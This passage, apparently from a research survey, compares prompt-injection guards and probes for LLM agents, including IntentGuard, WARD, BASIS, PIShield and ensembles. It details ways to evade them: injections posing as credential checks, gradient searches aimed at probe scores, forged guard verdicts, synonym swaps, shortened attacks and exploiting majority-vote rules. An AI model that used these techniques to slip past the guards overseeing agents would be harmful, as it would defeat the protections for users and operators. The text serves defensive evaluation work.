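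Kang and colleagues' own check shows that the list is incomplete. During the PAIR attack, they compared the instructions the model listed with those it carried out. The model carried out 30.2% of the instructions they checked, and over a third of these (10.9% of the total) were missing from its list.

### What the added context leaves undecided

Kang and colleagues concede that some tasks require a model to follow instructions in retrieved data. They argue that the only secure way to allow this is for the user to mark the data as trusted. The user then has to decide what to trust, and may not know whether an email from the finance department is genuine. A user who marks the office manual as trusted also has to trust everyone who can edit it.

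The user's request doesn't fully determine which instructions are injected, because an attacker can present an extra step as part of that request. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The benchmark's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but their search raised it above 95%. The successful injection they print presents the attacker's steps as a credential check that the model must complete before doing what the user asked, and repeating the request is little help against an attack framed this way.

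A guard with the same information has the same difficulty with the calendar note. It can confirm that the user wants to reschedule a meeting and that the request doesn't include the deletion, but many legitimate steps aren't in the request either. It can't determine from the request or the note whether the company actually has the logging policy.

### Whether context gives the attacker more to work with

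Context makes the attack harder for a stranger, because the injection has to fit a request that the attacker can't see. But the attacker can narrow the range of likely requests by choosing where to put the injection. A note in a calendar invitation, for example, only has to fit the few things that people do with invitations.

A guard that is a language model also gives the attacker another decision to influence. The attacker can give reasons why the extra step is necessary, and a longer context leaves room for more elaborate ones. Kang and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed parts of IntentGuard. PAIR succeeded about 30% of the time with only the list at the start of the reasoning, compared with less than 10% with both lists. They describe a common pattern in which the model first makes a harmless list and the attack then leads it to a different conclusion.

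IntentGuard did far better than PromptArmor under the same kinds of attack, which still favours adding context. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because IntentGuard also checks the target during its real run, while PromptArmor makes a separate call to a model.

An agent's context can also contain attacker text, because it includes documents the agent read earlier. An attacker could plant both a page that announces the logging policy and an invitation that applies it. A guard that checks the invitation against the context would then find support for the deletion. The operator can prevent this by giving the guard only the user's request and the proposed action, but then the guard could not learn of a genuine policy that required the deletion.

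## Guards designed to withstand joint attacks

Even a guard that has the context to recognise an injection must resist text written to change its verdict. Some developers train the guard on such text, and others look for signs of a hijack inside the target model. An operator can also combine several guards, hoping that each will catch attacks the others miss.

### Training on attacks aimed at both models

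Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, built a guard for agents that browse the web. It receives the user's request, the page's HTML and a screenshot, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict. The two versions have 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Training has three stages:

1. The guard learns from 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless. The harmless ones include pages with an added innocent message in the same kind of banner or comment that carries the attacks.
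2. It then trains on 10,500 malicious examples that also contain text addressed to the guard, such as a request to ignore suspicious content. Another 10,500 harmless examples keep it from flagging too much.
3. Gemini 3 Flash attacks the guard, with up to five attempts per example. It sees the guard's reasoning and a record of earlier attempts. The guard then trains on the attacks that got through, and the cycle runs three times.

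The second stage imitates a joint attack, since each example is designed to influence both models. In the third stage, a language model checks whether each candidate is a plausible injection, but no candidate is tested on an agent. The guard therefore trains against evasion, but some of the attacks it learns from might not hijack a real target.

Cao and colleagues tested the second stage by adding forged verdicts that labelled the page benign in the guard's own output format. The training data did not contain these texts. Without the second stage, the smaller guard caught between 35% and 100% of the attacks across 15 combinations of test set and location on the page, and the larger one caught between 17% and 99%. With the second stage, both caught every attack. But a forged verdict is unusual on a web page, so the guard may have learned to treat it as a sign of an attack, and ordinary prose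 arguing that the page is benign would be a harder test.

Cao and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker used in training had ten attempts on unfamiliar sites and beat the two versions on 3.12% and 5.62% of the samples. Ten attempts are few, and in the BrowseSafe++ test the attacker's success rate was still rising after eight.

In the second attack, GPT-5.1 used PIArena, a separate test framework, to rewrite injections over several generations for 1,700 text tasks such as question answering and summarization. The average success rate was about 3% against either version of WARD, compared with 92% against Prompt Guard and about 45% against DataSentinel. This is better evidence because the attacker and the type of text both differed from those used in training. However, Cao and colleagues give no false positive rate for these texts, and a guard trained on web pages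 could also reach 3% by flagging most plain documents.

On ordinary web tasks, WARD flagged only 0.20% to 0.35% of the agents' steps. It took a little over two seconds per step on a high-end graphics card, which was less time than the agents took, so it can check a page while the agent decides what to do. The application still has to hold the agent's action until WARD finishes its check.

Cao and colleagues have released WARD's weights, but their tests include no gradient attack that uses them. They exclude attacks that change a page's pixels imperceptibly, arguing that such attacks need the agent's model or a stand-in for it and are less practical. An attacker with the released weights could still run a token search against WARD's text input.

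### BASIS and its two probes

A text classifier has to infer from wording whether an injection is present. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, instead use the target's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights. For the last token of the prompt, BASIS adds up the weight that a head gives to the developer's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and to the untrusted data, $S_{\text{data}}$, and computes

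$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}}+S_{\text{data}}}.$$

(The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A value near 1 means the head draws mostly on the instructions, and a value near 0 means it draws mostly on the data.

Two linear probes use these ratios. The existence probe estimates whether the data contains an injection. The breach probe estimates whether the target will follow it. Qin and colleagues trained the breach probe only on injections whose outcome they had observed. BASIS blocks an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

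BASIS is designed to avoid blocking attacks that would have failed anyway, so a user can still get, for example, a summary of an email that contains a weak injection. With one moderately protective prompt, Qwen3-8B resisted 450 of 500 injections in a sentiment task. The other detectors blocked at least 90% of those failed injections, while BASIS blocked 6.2% of them and let 1.2% of all the attacks succeed.

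Qin and colleagues then tested white-box attacks that combined the target loss with the score of one probe. They ran the attacks with GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable text, on the same model, task and prompt.

| Attack | Inputs | Target hijacked without BASIS | Share of hijacks blocked | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary templates | 500 | 10% | 94% | 0.6% |
| GCG against the breach probe | 50 | 90% | 73% | 24% |
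| AutoDAN against the breach probe | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GCG against the existence probe | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDAN against the existence probe | 50 | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The lift can also be calculated from these figures. BASIS let through about 412 of the ordinary attacks, and only 3 of those hijacked the target, for a lift of about 0.07. A breach probe should work this way, letting through mostly attacks that the target resists. With GCG against the breach probe, 15 inputs passed and 12 of them hijacked the target, so the lift rose to about 0.89 and the probe lost most of the advantage of predicting the target's behaviour.

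The 24% comes from 12 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. The decision rule may have contributed to these successes, because BASIS blocks an input only when both probes agree, so an attacker needs to fool just one. Blocking on the existence probe alone might have stopped more of these inputs, but it would also have blocked every attack the target resisted.

BASIS needs no extra model run, but the breach probe depends on the target model's behaviour. An operator who changes that model would have to collect new outcomes and retrain the probe.

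### Why another probe seemed to resist the same attack

*PIShield* (2025) reports a much better result from a similar test. Its probe is a linear classifier on the activations of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which need not be the target model. The white-box attacker used GCG with a combined loss that weighted its two terms equally. On four sets of 100 examples, the probe missed 0% to 2% of the optimized injections. The paper suggests that the attacker's two goals may conflict, because an injection that steers the target also becomes easier to detect.

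The BASIS result shows that this is not true of every probe. The *PIShield* search also ran for only 100 rounds, with one setting of the weight. Derya and Sunar's attacks on RTV took more than 500 rounds on average, and the useful range of weights in other attacks was narrow. *PIShield* gives only detection rates for this test, not the hijack rate, so a reader can't tell whether the attack achieved one goal by sacrificing the other or failed at both.

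Even a small search can weaken a probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests a probe that looks for jailbreaks as the target model begins to answer. An attacker who picked the lowest-scoring of 21 candidates reduced detection on Llama to 65%, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. In another test on Llama, the probe stopped every attack but also every harmless answer.

### Whether a probe sees more than a text classifier

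Probes on the target's activations may share the target's weaknesses, because any misreading of the text affects the activations too. But they may also have information no text classifier has, since the activations reflect how the target is responding to the specific prompt.

The BASIS probes provide some support for the second view. Qin and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random successful attack above a random failed one (0.5 is guesswork). The breach probe averaged 0.953 over six models and four tasks, while the existence probe's score reached 0.707 when they used it to predict breaches. The two probes also relied on largely different attention heads. Recognising an injection and predicting a hijack are thus partly separate problems, and the activations contain evidence about both.

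But Qin and colleagues compared BASIS with text detectors trained only to recognise injections. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same record of successful and failed attacks and also give it the developer's prompt. That classifier might predict many of the same hijacks as BASIS.

The first view has support too. In *PIShield*, no layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave good detection before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The probe apparently depends on the model's learned ability to recognise instructions. If the target treats a planted account number as an ordinary fact, it may pay the wrong account, and an existence probe may miss the attack for the same reason. A breach probe might catch it, but the BASIS injections are all explicit requests for a fixed piece of text, so the tests can't show whether it would.

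Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a simpler reason to doubt probes' high scores. The usual test compares moments just after an injection with other moments of the same run, and those differ in much more than the injection. They tested a standard recipe from other researchers on six open models in AgentDojo. A baseline that used only position in the conversation and text lengths, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

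They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without an attack, and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the moments from clean runs and 98% of the harmless notices in applications they had been trained on. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, the retrained probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

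In applications absent from the training data, the probe raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written without special formatting. The same training data also improved a text-only filter, so part of the gain came from the data rather than from the use of activations. Kale and Vishwanath did not study adaptive attacks.

They note that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, so it works well as a first filter that sends suspicious text to a slower check. Text that evades the probe never reaches the slower check, so an attacker has to fool only the probe and the target model, however good the slower check is.

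### Combining guards with different weaknesses

Image researchers tried combining defences long before this. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three combinations, two with components designed to work together and one of three independent defences. An attacker who adapted to each combination defeated all three with small changes to the images. *ATHENA* (2020) argued for many diverse weak defences, because a set of two or three rarely covers every type of attack.

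In a hypothetical example, 1,000 injections and 10,000 harmless documents reach two guards. Each guard misses 100 injections and flags 1% of the harmless documents, and the application blocks anything either guard flags. The two guards' false alarms are unrelated to each other.

| Guards | Injections missed | Harmless documents blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 100 | 100 |
| Two guards, unrelated misses | 10 | 199 |
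| Two guards, 80 misses in common | 80 | 199 |

In the last row, the second guard stops 20 more injections but nearly doubles the false alarms. The operator could instead lower the first guard's threshold until it blocks 199 harmless documents, as many as the two guards block together. If that reduces its misses to 70, the second guard isn't worth its cost. Five guards that each independently block 1% of harmless documents would together block about 4.9%.

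A majority vote reduces false alarms but makes attacks easier. With three such guards whose errors are unrelated, a vote would block only about 3 of the harmless documents but miss 28 injections, while blocking every document that any guard flags would miss one. An adaptive attacker has to fool only two guards under a majority vote, but all three if one flag is enough to block.

Published results rarely include the overlap needed for this calculation. Nahin and colleagues measured an average evasion rate of 82% across four guards, which allows only a rough estimate. Each guard flagged 18% of prompts on average, so if all four received the same prompts, together they flagged at most 72%. At least 28% then passed every guard, and the true figure could be much higher.

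*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guards from six developers, and every one did worse on new prompts than on public ones. The most accurate guard overall fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The paper scores each guard separately, so its results don't show whether the guards missed the same prompts. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) says that an ensemble depends on its training distribution as much as a single detector does.

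In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested combinations of very different detectors. One compares text with known attack phrases and their synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced the key words with synonyms missing from its list. Another looks for sudden changes in writing style but ignores texts under 100 tokens, so shortening the attacks reduced its detections from 20 to zero.

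The full set of detectors still caught all 20 shortened attacks, and it caught 14 when its trained classifier was removed. This shows that an attack on one detector need not work on another. But Munirathinam had adapted the attacks to only one component, whereas He and colleagues adapted theirs to the whole combination. Adding the synonym detector also raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 in a set of 339 harmless sentences containing trigger words.

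Other tests of ensembles are too small to support firm conclusions. *GuardNet* (2026) reports testing an ensemble of small neural networks on sets of 50 and 200 records. Even a detector that catches every attack in a set of 50 could plausibly miss about 6% of similar attacks.

The extra memory needed depends on which guards the operator adds. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports requirements from 91 MB for a small detector to 26 GB for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

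A guard that checks something other than the incoming text may add more protection than another text classifier. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The application's code also included a filter that checked responses before they reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

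Such a filter does not follow instructions, so text that hijacks the target can't also hijack the filter. It works when the operator can state in advance what must never leave the system. It would help much less with the calendar note, where the user may want the file deleted.

### Choosing the guard at random

An operator could also choose a guard at random for each document, so that the attacker doesn't know which one to prepare for. If an injection evades only one of three guards, it passes a third of the time, and at least one of ten independent attempts passes about 98% of the time. Running all three guards would block every attempt, but would take more computation.

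There seem to be no direct tests of randomized injection guards. Yao and colleagues did not test their proposal to change the guard's policies over time. SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence, randomly alters several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* reports that this can require as many as ten extra model runs per prompt. An attacker can optimize an input over many random alterations, as with the retokenizing defence described earlier.

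The *SecInfer* defence offers indirect evidence that hiding a defence's configuration helps. It produces several answers under different system prompts and uses a judge to choose among them. Liu and colleagues found that the target did the user's task less well under attack when the attacker knew those prompts. However, they tested only fixed prompts inside the target's own system, with no guard that changed from one document to the next.

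### Developers' tests and outside tests

The robustness figures for WARD, BASIS and *PIShield* come from the teams that built them. WARD dates from May 2026 and BASIS from August, so outsiders have had little time to attack either. *SelfGrader* (2026) also reports its developers' own tests of a jailbreak guard, with attacks that use feedback from both the guard and the target model. The guard remained stable, while Prompt Guard let through 93% of the prompts from one attack.

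Defences with similar claims have often done poorly in outside tests. DataSentinel and JBShield both did well in their developers' adaptive tests before other researchers defeated them. Kale and Vishwanath independently tested a common way to train probes, but their tests covered only false alarms and ordinary attacks, so it is still unknown how those probes would perform against an optimizer.

Comparisons between competing defences are weaker outside tests, because the team running them wants its own defence to win, but they can still expose fragile results. Qin and colleagues found that Attention Tracker, an older detector that also uses the target's attention, had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on all six of their models. In *PIShield*, the same detector missed 55% of injections on average and flagged at least 98% of clean documents in two sets of long texts.

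Part of the difference comes from how detection was measured. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and Qin and colleagues calculated it separately for each task, but an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which inputs will arrive. In *PIShield*, no single threshold kept both false positives and false negatives low for Attention Tracker across four sets of short texts. A detector can therefore rank attacks perfectly within each task and still be unusable in an assistant that handles several tasks.
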